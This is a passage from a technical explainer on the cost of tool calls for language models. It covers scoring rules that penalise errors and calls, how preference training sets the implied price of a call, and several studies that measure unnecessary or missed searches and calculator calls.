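A penalty for errors thus makes calls more attractive, because each added percentage point of accuracy both earns reward and avoids a penalty. Calling must also score higher than refusing, which requires q − k(1 − q) > α.

If a question has p = 0.7 and q = 0.9 and a call has a cost of 0.3, the model should answer from memory when there is no penalty for errors, because the call adds only 0.2. The table shows what happens as the penalty grows.

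| Penalty k | Answer unaided | Call, then answer | Refuse | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0 | Answer unaided |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0 | Call |
| 3 | −0.20 | 0.30 | 0 | Call |
| 9 | −2.00 | −0.30 | 0 | Refuse |

All four rows are consistent with the correctness-first order of the six categories, which requires only that α be between 0 and 1 and that k be larger than α. So the same order and the same penalty for a call can lead to any of the three actions.

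The last row assumes that the model has to answer after calling. Suppose the search returns a page with a clear and correct answer 85% of the time, and the model is right one time in three otherwise, so q is still 0.9. If the model can refuse when there is no clear page, calling is worth 0.85 − 0.3 = 0.55, which makes it the best choice even at a penalty of 9. So a tool may be worth calling partly because the model can tell from a poor result that it should not answer.

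Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, make the same complaint about rankings. OpenAI, where some of them work, specifies only that a correct answer is better than no answer, and no answer is better than a wrong one. They call this ranking vague. Confidently inventing what an acronym stands for does less harm than inventing a weight limit for a lift, but both count as wrong. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* adds that if the threshold is left unstated, no single model will be best in general unless it is always correct, whereas one model may be best at every setting if the threshold is stated.

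Kalai and colleagues therefore put the scoring rule in the question. They gave 4,326 factual questions to four leading models of late 2025, and scored right answers at +1, refusals at 0 and wrong answers at −1. Stating this rule in the prompt raised the average score of all four models, from 0.05 to 0.18 for GPT-5 and from 0.02 to 0.22 for Grok 4. When wrong answers lost 3 or 9 points, the models refused more often, but all four still scored below zero, which is worse than refusing every question. Knowing the penalty helps a model only to the extent that it can estimate its own chance of being right.

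*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains that estimate directly. The model gives an answer along with a confidence c, and the rule is to refuse whenever c is below the threshold t. The reward is an average over many thresholds rather than the score at one. Here is the calculation when all thresholds count equally. Let v be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let a refusal earn t. For thresholds up to c, the model answers and earns v. For the rest, it refuses and earns t. The average is vc + (1 − c²)/2, which rises and falls with

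v − (c − v)²

The term v rewards correctness, and the squared term penalizes the distance between the stated confidence and the result. For a given answer, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating the true chance that the answer is right. Someone can then choose t after training. The rule for tool calls would need a good estimate of q as well as p, because a model can be unsure of an answer and have no tool that would help.

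### Why preference pairs don't fix the price

Training on more pairs from the ranking cannot, in general, teach a model when a tool call is worth making. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) proves that no algorithm given only which of two responses is better can always find the best available model, however many comparisons it gets. This is because improving a model on one prompt may make it worse on another. In the paper's example, one model corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, while another has slightly better style on two others. The second model wins two comparisons to one, even if the medical correction matters hundreds of times more.

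Such trade-offs also occur in practice. When Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 validation examples through a DPO run, the average loss fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than at the start. Nothing in the data indicated which examples the model should sacrifice. With tool calls, the pairs nc–tc and tc–nw each count as one win, although one saves a search and the other prevents a wrong answer.

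The Bradley–Terry model is supposed to recover how much better one response is than another from how often each wins. But a fixed ranking produces the same label every time. A right answer beats a wrong one in 100% of comparisons, and between two equally correct answers, the one that used fewer searches also wins 100% of the time. Whitfill and Slocum point out that frequencies near 100% can come from either a corrected spelling mistake or a corrected piece of medical advice.

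*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) analyzes how such labels affect training. Under Bradley–Terry, a response wins with certainty only if its score is infinitely higher than the other's. The loss on a pair with score gap z is −log σ(z), which is 0.31 at a gap of 1, 0.007 at 5 and 0.00005 at 10. The loss keeps falling as the gap grows but never reaches zero. In the limit, training gives the losing response a probability of zero.

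DPO normally uses a penalty to limit how far the model drifts from its starting point. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues show that when the labels never vary, the optimum is the same however strong the penalty is. Such labels imply an infinite gap in reward between the preferred and rejected responses, which no finite penalty can offset. For a question about 37 × 48, the optimum puts all the probability on answering 1,776 without a calculator, even if the model was originally bad at multiplication. The model can memorise that answer from the training pairs, but this doesn't show it whether to use the calculator on the next sum.

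Actual training stops long before the gaps become infinite, and the stopping point partly determines how large the penalty for a call is relative to the penalty for a wrong answer. In a simplified case, each sampled response has its own score, all scores start at zero, and training uses every pair from a group of eight responses. In the first step, each score moves in proportion to its wins minus its losses. If the group has five nc responses and one of each other category, each nc response beats three others and moves by +3. The tc response loses to five and beats two, so it moves by −3, and the nw response moves by −5. The gap between nc and tc is then 6 and the gap between nc and nw is 8, so the penalty for a call is 6/8 = 0.75 of the penalty for a wrong answer.

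If training continues, the smallest gaps between neighbouring categories receive the largest updates, so the gaps become nearly equal after a very long time. The price then approaches 0.5, even though the developer has changed only the number of training steps.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues say classic reinforcement learning from human feedback is less exposed to this problem because developers regularise the reward model, which keeps its scores finite. Their remedy, identity preference optimisation (IPO), limits the gaps because it in effect rewards a response according to the share of sampled responses it would beat, which can't exceed 100%. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes the practical version as a squared loss with a target margin of 1 for each pair, so the loss rises again if the gap exceeds the target.

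Even when the gaps between categories are bounded, the developer has not chosen their sizes. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) writes the IPO objective as an explicit function of how the developer samples the responses for comparison. Applied to the ranking, this makes the penalty for a call depend on the mix of categories. If ties count as half a win, the group with five nc responses again gives a penalty of 0.75, while a group with three nc, two tc, two nw and one tw gives 0.56. The penalty therefore varies from prompt to prompt with the mix, and it is higher here for the prompt where more of the samples were right without a tool.

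Whitfill and Slocum propose asking labellers how much better one response is than the other. Their five labellers compared more than 25,000 pairs of responses and stated how much they would pay to get the better one in each pair. This took about 6% to 10% longer per pair than only picking a winner. The amounts included 6.34 for replacing a useless reply about data structures with a full answer, and 0.13 for a slightly more formal explanation of the term "nuclear family". In training, these amounts replace the fixed target margin, so a pair with a larger stated value gets a larger margin.

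On pairs held out of training, the model that learned from the stated amounts predicted them with 56% less squared error than a model that learned only from winners. The test used the same kind of amounts, so it shows that the labellers were consistent enough to predict, but not that they were right. For tool calls, the method would require only two amounts. If a user would pay a dollar to turn a wrong answer into a right one and a cent to avoid waiting for a search, α is 0.01.

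## How can one tell that a tool call was unnecessary?

Suppose a developer has settled on a price, so that the model should call a tool only when q − p > α. The log of a finished attempt contains the search, the results and the answer, but not p or q, so the developer still can't tell from it which calls were wasteful. Researchers also use "unnecessary" in at least three senses:

- In hindsight: the model would have been right without the call.
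- By expected gain: judged beforehand, the call would improve the chance of a right answer by less than its price.
- By the chain of evidence: someone could delete the call from the finished attempt and the remaining steps would still support the answer.

These often give different results, even on the Suez question. Suppose the penalty for each call is 0.1. A model with a weak memory recalls the year 20% of the time, and one with a good memory recalls it 90% of the time. For both, one search raises the chance of a right answer to 95%, and a second search to check the first raises it to 97%.

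| Call | In hindsight | By expected gain | By the chain of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak memory: the search finds 1869, and the model would have guessed 1859 | needed | needed | needed |
| Weak memory: the search finds 1869, and the model would have guessed 1869 by luck | unnecessary | needed | needed |
| Good memory: the search finds 1869, but this time the model would have written 1859 | needed | unnecessary | needed |
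| Weak memory: the search finds only the Panama Canal, and a new search finds 1869 | unnecessary | needed | unnecessary |
| Either model: a second search confirms 1869 | unnecessary | unnecessary | unnecessary |

A hindsight label would mark one in five of the weak model's searches as unnecessary, although all of them were worth making. The confirming search looks unnecessary in all three senses at the current penalty per call. If the penalty were 0.01, the gain of 0.02 would justify the search, but it would still be unnecessary in hindsight and by the chain of evidence.

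### Running the model with and without the tool

Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, directly measured whether a tool call was unnecessary in hindsight. They gave each question to a model three times: without the tool, with an instruction to use it, and with a free choice. They defined a model as truly needing help if its score without the tool fell below an acceptable level, and the tool's true utility as the score with it minus the score without it. They tested six open models and GPT-5.5 on three sets of questions for a search engine and three for a calculator.

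In their main search test, models wrote a paragraph about each of 500 people, places and other entities taken from real ChatGPT conversations. GPT-4o split each paragraph into claims and checked them on the web. The score is the share of claims that were correct. Here are the results for five of the models, with the percentage of questions on which each model searched in brackets.

| Model | Never search | Always search | Model decides | Best choice in hindsight |
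|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 (61%) |
| Qwen3-30B-IT | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.82 (95%) | 0.87 (60%) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 (100%) | 0.83 (57%) |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 (39%) |

The models erred by searching both too much and too little. Llama searched every time, while Mistral never searched and scored 13 points lower than it would have by always searching. GPT-OSS-120B searched half as often as would have been best in hindsight.

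Wu and colleagues also sorted the GPT-OSS-120B scores into low (up to 0.1), middle and high (0.9 or above). Of the 350 questions with a low or middle score without search, 154 (44%) moved into a higher band with search. Of the 150 with a high score without search, 48 (32%) moved into a lower band. An unnecessary call can therefore reduce accuracy as well as cost money, because poor search results can replace a good answer from memory.

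By these bands, searching helped on 31% of questions. But searching was the best choice in hindsight on 61%, because that measure counts any rise in the score, however small. The same runs therefore give very different rates of unnecessary calls, depending on how large an improvement must be to count.

The last column also reflects some luck. Suppose every question were alike, and a model were right 85% of the time unaided and 86% of the time after a search, with the two results independent. No rule for deciding in advance whether to search could beat 86%, but someone who saw both answers and kept the better one would get 1 − 0.15 × 0.14 = 98%. Wu and colleagues describe their optimum as an upper bound for this reason. The problem is probably worst for GPT-5.5, which they had to run with random sampling. They ran the open models without it, but errors in GPT-4o's judgements can still make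 one paragraph look better than another, and they checked those judgements against people's on only 100 examples.

Measuring the expected gain would take many more runs. For the model with the good memory, p is 0.9 and q is 0.95, so the gain is 0.05. Eight attempts with the search and eight without estimate that gain with a standard error of 0.13, which is larger than both the gain itself and the penalty of 0.1. Reducing the standard error to 0.02 would take about 340 attempts of each kind for a single question.

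Wu and colleagues asked each model whether it knew the answer or needed help, without mentioning a tool, so that they could compare its reported need with its true need. GPT-OSS-120B mostly searched when it had reported a need. Llama searched regardless of what it had reported, and GPT-5.5 sometimes searched after reporting that it needed no help. Wu and colleagues treat each call as a sign that the model expected the tool to be useful. That assumption may not hold for Llama, since a model that searches on every question may just have learned to use any tool in its prompt.

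The calculator results show that a reliable tool doesn't always help. On GSM-Hard, a set of word problems with large numbers, Llama used the calculator 97% of the time and scored 0.02. It scored 0.14 when it used the calculator on only 20% of the problems and answered the rest unaided. The calculator made no arithmetic errors, but the model often failed to use it properly, so q was lower than p.

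Wu and colleagues then trained small classifiers to predict, from a model's internal activity, whether it needed help, and in most cases these were more accurate than the models' own reports. Predicting whether a call would help proved much harder, because that also depends on what the tool returns and how the model uses it. A model can need help that the tool doesn't provide. On GSM-Hard, letting the need classifier decide raised Mistral's calculator use from 5% to 43% of problems and lowered its score from 0.51 to 0.43.

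### A bias towards calling

Three of the five models in the table searched less often than would have been best in hindsight, but most complaints are about searching too often. Sun, Liu and colleagues report in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* that neither prompting nor step-by-step reasoning selectively reduces needless calls.

Shi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call* (a different paper with the same main title), tested six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters on the benchmark When2Call. The models made a call 92% to 99% of the time when that was the correct response, but when it wasn't, they avoided making one only 2% to 42% of the time.

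These low figures don't mean that the models already knew the answers. In Shi and colleagues' example, a user asks for music on Spotify without naming the song or the device, and the model calls the player instead of asking for those details. The call is wrong because the model lacks the inputs for it. This error is closer to tool hallucination than to searching for a date the model could recall.

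Shi and colleagues looked for the cause inside the models. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that split a model's internal activity into separate features, to find features that are active before tool calls and others that are active before requests for missing information. They let m be the average activity of the call features minus that of the request features, and fitted

P(call) = σ(βm + β₀)

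β₀ was positive for all six models, which indicates a bias toward calling the tool. If only the balance between the features mattered, β₀ would be zero and the model would call half the time at m = 0. For Qwen3.5-4B, the fitted probability at that point was 89%. The zero point depends on how one measures and averages the features, but the bias also appeared in 34 of 36 variations of the autoencoders. It was already detectable in Qwen3.5-4B before post-training, so rewards for using tools can't be its only source.

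A positive β₀ is a fault only if the harms of the resulting calls outweigh their benefits. According to *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering* (2026), those harms can include irreversible side effects as well as delay and expense. But reducing needless calls can easily increase missed ones. When Shi and colleagues added an instruction to ask before acting if details were missing, Qwen3.5-9B correctly held back 79% of the time, up from 38%, but made only 68% of the correct calls, down from 96%. Cancelling the offset inside the model gave a better balance, with the model correctly holding back 55% of the time and making 92% of the correct calls. The same method did not help one of the two Gemma models and lowered the other's overall accuracy.

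### Deleting calls from a finished attempt

Running a model with and without a tool doesn't show which of ten searches in a long attempt mattered, so Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-PO*, examined attempts call by call. They collected 221 attempts by Qwen3.5 models (9 and 27 billion parameters) at GAIA, a benchmark of questions that can take many steps with web pages, files and code. Another language model, Qwen3.8-27B, marked every call that could be deleted or merged into a neighbouring call without breaking the chain of evidence.

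Calls marked as removable appeared in 183 attempts (82.8%) and made up 68.0% of all calls. The larger model did little better than the smaller one, with removable calls in 80.2% of its attempts compared with 85.7%. Ye and colleagues grouped the waste into three forms, which can occur together.

| Form of waste | What the model does | Share of the 183 attempts | Wrong answers among them |
|---|---|---|---|
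| No new information | Searches off the topic, confirms a settled fact again, or splits one query into several | 90.7% | 42.2% |
| Repetition | Makes nearly the same call and gets nearly the same result | 63.4% | 68.1% |
| Missed evidence | Ignores a useful clue and searches elsewhere | 41.5% | 73.7% |

So the most common form of unnecessary call is associated with the fewest errors. This doesn't show that repetition or missed evidence causes wrong answers, because a hard question can lead to these behaviors and to wrong answers.

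In one attempt, the 9B model reached its limit of 20 calls without giving an answer. Only five of the calls advanced the task. A link to a World Bank table with the relevant figures appeared in its search results six times, and the model never opened it. Removing the fifteen calls that didn't help would have saved money, but the model also needed to open the table, and a penalty for every call doesn't encourage that.

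The 68.0% figure comes from a judge's reading of finished attempts. Ye and colleagues tested the judge against a simple rule for near-duplicate calls in a later set of 7,964 calls. The rule flagged 1,307 of them, and the judge marked 99.8% of those as removable. This is good evidence that the judge can identify repetition, the easiest kind of unnecessary call to recognise, but it doesn't show that the judge can separate a pointless check from a prudent one. In the later set, the judge was also given the correct answer, and it marked 61.0% of the untrained 9B model's calls as removable. Checking a correct first result looks superfluous when the answer is available, but the model didn't have the answer when it made the call.

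### Asking people which attempt was more efficient

In *RideWay*, Han, Fang and colleagues (2026) compared tool-call counts with human preferences. They ran 24 models as booking agents for a simulated Chinese ride-hailing service and kept pairs of attempts in which both agents completed the same task. Annotators read the transcripts without seeing any counts and chose the more efficient attempt.

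From 320 of these comparisons, Han and colleagues fitted a score:

score = success × 0.884^(extra calls) × 0.783^(extra turns)

Success is 1 or 0, and a turn is a message from the agent to the user. Calls and turns are "extra" if they exceed the median number that people needed when they played the agent. Four extra calls lower the score to 0.61, and so do two extra turns, so an extra turn lowers the score about as much as two extra calls.

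They then tested the score on 75 comparisons from other tasks in which the annotator had a preference.

| How the two attempts differ | Pairs | Score agrees with the annotator |
|---|---|---|
| By more than three extra turns | 41 | 100% |
| By one to three extra turns | 12 | 58.3% |
| Only in tool calls | 22 | 50.0% |

In the first two rows combined, agreement is 90.6% on the 53 pairs that differ in turns, but most of that agreement comes from pairs with large gaps. Among the 22 pairs that differ only in tool calls, the annotator preferred the attempt with fewer calls in 11 and the one with more calls in the other 11.

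Han and colleagues judged that in all 11 cases where the annotator preferred more calls, the extra calls were mainly for verification. In one case, a passenger asked for a male driver and no smoking, then changed the time of the ride. One agent rebooked with five calls and dropped the preferences, while the other used ten and applied them again. In another case, an agent planning a sightseeing tour made 28 calls instead of 20, and 18 of the 28 checked travel times between stops.

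With only 22 pairs, the even split is compatible with a true rate from about 30% to 70%. The annotators also didn't pay for the calls, so their choices don't show what a check is worth to someone who does. Still, carelessness alone doesn't explain the split, because a second annotator agreed with the first on 78.3% of 23 such pairs. The score agreed with them on 52.2% and 60.9%, so people evidently see something in the transcripts that the number of calls leaves out.

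The same data allow a small test of strict priority. Ranking attempts by extra turns, with extra calls only as a tie-breaker, predicted 80.0% of the preferences, against 78.7% for the fitted score. This difference is too small to show which is better. Ranking by calls first predicted 42.7%, which is worse than random guessing.

### Consequences for rewards that count calls

A reward of correctness minus λ × calls doesn't require anyone to label individual calls. Lucky guesses average out over many attempts, so a search earns more than answering from memory if it raises average correctness by more than λ.

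This protects a call only if the grade measures the call's benefit. Both ride bookings passed the success check, so a reward that penalises calls favours the agent that dropped the passenger's preferences. A developer who wants agents to keep such preferences has to include them in the grade, because lowering λ would weaken the incentive to drop them but not reverse it.

Confirming calls are hard to protect even when the grade is complete, because every call is penalized but few change whether the answer is right. Suppose a group of eight rollouts on the Suez question has four that search once and are right 95% of the time, and four that search again to confirm the date and are right 97% of the time. All eight are right with probability 0.95⁴ × 0.97⁴ = 72%. In those groups the rollouts differ only in their search penalty, so training discourages the check. Even if λ is 0.01 and the check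 is worth making, whether the model keeps making it depends on how strongly training responds to the other 28% of groups.

Ye and colleagues found some evidence that training a model to make fewer calls also removes useful ones. After they trained the 9B model this way, their judge classed 21% of the calls that had disappeared as necessary and 58% as repetition. A program can detect an exact repeat without knowing p, q or the right answer, so a developer can penalise repeats more heavily, as *CARE-PO* does, without increasing the penalty for a first attempt to check a fact.

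## Can a model be taught to call a tool only when it needs one?

A judge can label a tool call unnecessary once the attempt is over, but the model has to decide before it makes the call. Xu and colleagues therefore estimate p, the model's chance of answering correctly without the tool, for every training question. They then train the model to answer without the tool when p is high and to call it when p is low.

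They tried this on two open models from 2024, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, with three tools. The models could use a calculator for sums, a search engine for TriviaQA questions, and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model about ninety times their size, for competition problems from the MATH collection. The training data included 10,000 questions each for the calculator and the search engine, and 7,500 for the reasoning model.

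### Estimating p

The two main estimates both come from asking the model the same question several times without a tool. One is agreement, the share of attempts that give the most common answer. The other is measured accuracy, the share that match the known correct answer. (The published version of the paper, from November 2025, adds a third estimate, based on the probabilities the model assigns to the tokens of its answer.)

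Agreement can mislead when a model keeps making the same mistake. One of the paper's examples is to find the greatest common divisor of 957 and 1537, which is 29. Suppose that in ten attempts the model answers 87 five times, 29 three times and something else twice. Agreement is 50%, but measured accuracy is only 30%. If the developer wants the model to call the tool whenever p is below 40%, agreement labels this question "answer" and measured accuracy labels it "call". Measuring accuracy requires an answer key, but only for the training questions.

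Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of p. If p is really 0.7 and the cut-off is 0.56, the model will get five or fewer right 15% of the time, and the question will get the wrong label. Most such errors fall near the cut-off, where calling the tool and answering without it are worth about the same.

Neither estimate measures q, the chance of a right answer with the tool, although a call is worthwhile only if q − p > α. This matters little if the tool is equally reliable on every question, because the model can then use a fixed cut-off and call whenever p < q − α. If q is the accuracy Llama reached when it always called, and α is the value Xu and colleagues chose for each tool, the cut-offs would be 0.79 for the calculator, 0.56 for search and 0.36 for the reasoning model. Xu and colleagues train models with different shares of "call" examples and compare the results, rather than calculating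 cut-offs this way.

### Two ways to train on the estimate

In what they call implicit modelling, Xu and colleagues sort the training questions by estimated p, pair those above the cut-off with a direct answer and those below it with a tool call, and run ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The trained model then either answers or calls the tool, with no further step. But the labels depend on the cost of a call, so changing that cost requires new labels and another training run.

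In explicit modelling, the model learns to give a confidence with each answer, and a program calls the tool if the confidence is below a cut-off. For example, a model asked when the Suez Canal opened might write "1869, 60%". If the cut-off is 56%, the program keeps that answer. If searches become nearly free and the developer raises the cut-off to 95%, the same output triggers a search without retraining. This method is slower because the model has to write an answer and a confidence even when the program then discards the answer.

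Neither method trains directly on the ranking that puts correctness first. For TriviaQA, Xu and colleagues didn't run the search engine during training. The "call" examples taught only the format of a request, so the model never saw whether a search led to a right answer. The ranking motivates the project, and the utility formula is used to score the finished models, but the cut-off determines how much correctness the model gives up to avoid a call.

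In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) came closer to training on the ranking. They ran 1,024 unaided attempts on grade-school word problems from GSM8K and built preference pairs in which a correct answer with few calls is preferred to one with excessive calls. Direct preference optimisation on these pairs cut the tool use of a 32-billion-parameter model by 82.8% and raised its accuracy by 3%. This comparison corresponds to nc over tc in the ranking, so it can only discourage calls. That suits GSM8K, where a model of that size seldom needs help, but a large cut in calls on easy problems is weak evidence that the model still calls a tool when it should.

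### What the trained models did

Here are the results for Llama on TriviaQA. The last two columns give the utility out of 100, first with the tool-call penalty of 0.4 that Xu and colleagues used and then with a penalty of 0.05.

| Policy | Correct | Questions with a search | Utility at 0.4 | Utility at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never search | 62.5% | 0% | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| Untrained model decides | 89.5% | 78.0% | 58.3 | 85.6 |
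| Implicit training, measured accuracy | 91.1% | 42.3% | 74.2 | 89.0 |
| Always search | 95.8% | 100% | 55.8 | 90.8 |

The trained model gives more correct answers than the untrained one, with little more than half the searches. Always searching still gives the most correct answers, and it has higher utility than the trained model when the cost of a search, α, is low enough. Their utilities are equal when 95.8 − 100α = 91.1 − 42.3α, which gives α ≈ 0.08. If twelve searches cost less than one correct answer is worth, the developer should either search every time or retrain with a higher cut-off.

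A model can make fewer calls without dropping the right ones, so it helps to compare each model with one that calls at random. If Llama searched on a random 78% of questions, it would be right on 62.5 + 0.78 × (95.8 − 62.5) = 88.5% of them. The untrained model, which picked the 78% itself, got 89.5%. The next table repeats this calculation for both models and all three tools. "Gain" is the model's accuracy minus the accuracy of random calling at the same rate, in percentage points.

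| Model and tool | Untrained: calls | Untrained: gain | Trained: calls | Trained: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, calculator | 75.0% | +0.3 | 45.2% | +17.4 |
| Llama, search | 78.0% | +1.0 | 42.3% | +14.5 |
| Llama, reasoning model | 50.1% | −0.7 | 55.5% | +16.8 |
| Qwen, calculator | 83.4% | +2.0 | 37.9% | +18.5 |
| Qwen, search | 89.6% | +0.2 | 59.1% | +13.8 |
| Qwen, reasoning model | 24.5% | −3.0 | 29.0% | +12.8 |

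The untrained models might as well have tossed a coin, even though their prompt told them to answer directly if they were confident. After implicit training on measured accuracy, the same models chose far better. (The calculation assumes that training didn't change how well they answer alone. The small negative gains may come from differences between the prompts.)

Xu and colleagues find the same pattern when they sort the test questions by how often the model gets them right unaided. Before training, the models called tools at a nearly constant rate at every difficulty level. After training, the call rate fell gradually as unaided accuracy rose. Both models also called the reasoning model slightly more often after training, and Llama's accuracy on those problems rose from 73.1% to 93.1%. So the training corrected both under-calling (answering alone when the tool was needed) and over-calling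 (using a tool that wasn't needed), rather than simply teaching the models to avoid calls.

As the share of training examples that contain a tool call rises, the model over-calls more and under-calls less. The sum of the two error rates was lowest at a share of 40% for the calculator and 30% for the other two tools. Xu and colleagues recommend using this minimum as a guide for choosing a model.

Adding the two rates, however, treats the errors as equally bad. Suppose the tool is always right, and the model either knows an answer or doesn't. An unnecessary call then loses α and a missed one loses 1 − α, so the two are equally bad only when α = 0.5. For the calculator, α is 0.2, which makes a missed call four times as bad as an unnecessary one, so the developer should accept more unnecessary calls than the lowest sum would suggest. Xu and colleagues also plot utility against the share of call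 examples, and report that the best share is lower for tools with a higher α. But the three tools were paired with different questions, so α may not be the only reason.

The choice of estimate affected utility more than the choice of training method. Under implicit training, using measured accuracy as the estimate instead of agreement raised utility by 6 to 14 points in all six combinations of model and tool. When both methods used measured accuracy, implicit and explicit training differed by at most about three points, with Llama doing better under implicit training and Qwen under explicit.

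A developer can also use these estimates without training the model, by sampling several answers to each new question and calling the tool when they disagree. Xu and colleagues tested this and several other untrained measures of confidence, giving each the cut-off that produced its highest utility. The best trained model still beat the best untrained alternative in every test, though by only 1.2 points for Qwen on TriviaQA, compared with 7.9 for Llama on arithmetic. The utility formula doesn't count the extra computation needed for sampling, which a trained model avoids.

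### When the score favours the less accurate model

Qwen's results on the MATH problems show how far the score can depart from the ranking. The penalty for each call to the reasoning model was 0.6.

| Policy | Correct | Questions with a call | Utility at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never call | 74.9% | 0% | 74.9 |
| Untrained, call when samples disagree | 97.8% | 38.6% | 74.6 |
| Explicit training, measured accuracy | 90.1% | 21.2% | 77.4 |
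| Always call | 96.2% | 100% | 36.2 |

Someone who puts correctness first would choose the policy based on agreement between samples, which gets 97.8% of problems right. But its utility is lower than that of the trained model, which makes more than four times as many mistakes, and slightly lower than that of never calling, which gets a quarter of the problems wrong. The formula is working as designed, because with a penalty of 0.6 per call, the 38.6 calls per hundred problems subtract slightly more utility than the 22.9 extra correct answers add.

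The agreement policy and the trained model score equally when 97.8 − 38.6α = 90.1 − 21.2α, which gives a tool-call penalty of α = 0.44. The agreement policy scores higher below that value and the trained model above it. The ranking allows values on either side of 0.44, so it doesn't determine which is better. The trained model comes out ahead in Xu and colleagues' comparison because they set α to 0.6.

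The test set may have had only 500 problems. The published paper describes 5,000, but in the first version, from March 2025, Xu and colleagues give the same figures under the heading Math500, the name of a 500-problem subset. With 500 problems, the 7.7-point difference in accuracy would still be well outside the margin of error, but chance could easily account for the 2.8-point difference in utility.

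### Tools that almost always work

Sun and colleagues object that Xu and colleagues tested their models with oracle tools, which return the correct answer whenever the model calls them. The description of the search engine mostly supports this objection. For each TriviaQA question, it retrieved the 100 highest-scoring passages. Xu and colleagues then kept those that contained the correct answer and had ChatGPT remove the irrelevant ones. A real search engine can't filter its results this way, because it doesn't have the answer. Also, in the prompts that let a model choose, a call consists only of the tool's name, so the model can't write a bad query or mistype a sum.

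A less reliable tool would shrink the benefit of training. If searches gave the right answer 80% of the time instead of 95.8%, and the trained Llama searched on the same questions, its accuracy would fall from 91.1% to 84.4% and its utility from 74.2 to 67.5. Its lead over never searching would fall from 11.7 points to 5.0. The actual drop could be larger, because obscure facts are hard both to remember and to find. On such questions p and q are both low, so a model that searches whenever p is below a cut-off will call a tool that won't help it. Wu and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to predict whether a call would help, rather than whether the model needed help.

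Both models in the experiment are small, and every task allows only one call, so the experiment doesn't test when to stop searching or whether to check a result. The figures have no margins of error. The arithmetic results for explicit training on agreement are identical for Llama and Qwen (90.7% correct, with calls on 61.7% of questions). This is probably a copying error, so those two results can't support any comparison.

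### Do newer models judge their own need better?

Some commercial models now distinguish well between questions that clearly need a search and questions that clearly don't, without special training by the developer who uses them. Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, gave five of these models 200 common-knowledge questions and 200 questions about news from 17 and 18 November 2025, which was after the models' training data ended, as far as the researchers could tell. One common-knowledge question asks which treaty regulates the trade in conventional arms, and one news question asks which precious metal fell by 3,900 rupees per 10 grams in New Delhi on a certain day. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on 90% to 92% of the news questions and on only 2 of the 200 common-knowledge questions.

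Part of this skill is responding to the wording of the question. About 58% of the news questions contained a clue such as a year or the word "recent", but only one of the common-knowledge questions did. Pathirage and Srijomkwan score the two models from −1 to 1 on how well they act on gaps in their knowledge. The models scored 0.83 to 0.85 on news questions with a clue and 0.57 to 0.58 on the 83 without one. A model can learn to search whenever it sees a recent date, without estimating p.

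Mistral Small searched on only 20% of the news questions and answered 38 of those 39 correctly. On 90 of the other 152, it chose the option "not enough information" instead of searching. The study ran each question once, and the instructions differed between products. GPT-5 mini, for instance, never received the sentence that discouraged needless searches. The study also had no questions in the middle range, where a model is right perhaps half the time and whether it should search depends on the cost of a call.

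Zeng and colleagues tested questions of varying difficulty. They had each model attempt every GSM8K problem eight times without tools, and called a problem simple for that model if it got at least half of the attempts right. They then let the model choose whether to use tools. The table gives the average number of calls per problem for three newer models and for the two families that Xu and colleagues trained.

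| Model | Simple problems | Complex problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.03 | 0.98 |

The newer models call tools less often, but only GPT-5.2 calls noticeably more on problems that are difficult for it, and it still makes no call on most of them. Claude Haiku 4.5 calls less on the problems that are difficult for it. However, GSM8K is a poor test for the strongest models. They fail so few of its problems that some of the "complex" ones may have a wrong answer in the key, which a calculator can't fix.

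On simple problems, the average accuracy of the six models in Zeng and colleagues' frontier group fell from 93.2% to 86.4% when they could use tools. Some of that drop comes from how Zeng and colleagues chose the simple problems. They picked ones the model had done well on without tools, so a few lucky runs raise the unaided figure. But Gemini 3 Pro fell from 98.0% to 86.5%, and luck alone is unlikely to explain a drop that large.

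A newer model of similar size isn't necessarily better calibrated either. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) compared Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3-8B, from the generation after Qwen2.5, in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*. They ran each question ten times without a tool and counted the tool as necessary if the model failed at least once.

| Model and questions | Over-calling | Under-calling | Total |
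|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic | 8.4% | 30.1% | 38.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, arithmetic | 38.2% | 3.5% | 41.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, factual | 14.9% | 15.9% | 30.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, factual | 13.2% | 17.9% | 31.1% |

The totals are almost the same for the two models, but on arithmetic Qwen3-8B calls tools too often and Llama too rarely, so a penalty on calls would help Qwen3-8B and make Llama worse. The totals also depend on a strict definition of need. Cheng and colleagues count a question as needing a call if the model fails it at least once in ten attempts. A model with a 95% chance of answering each question correctly would fail at least once on 40% of them. Answering those without a tool would count as under-calling, although a call could raise accuracy by at most five points.

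### Knowing and acting

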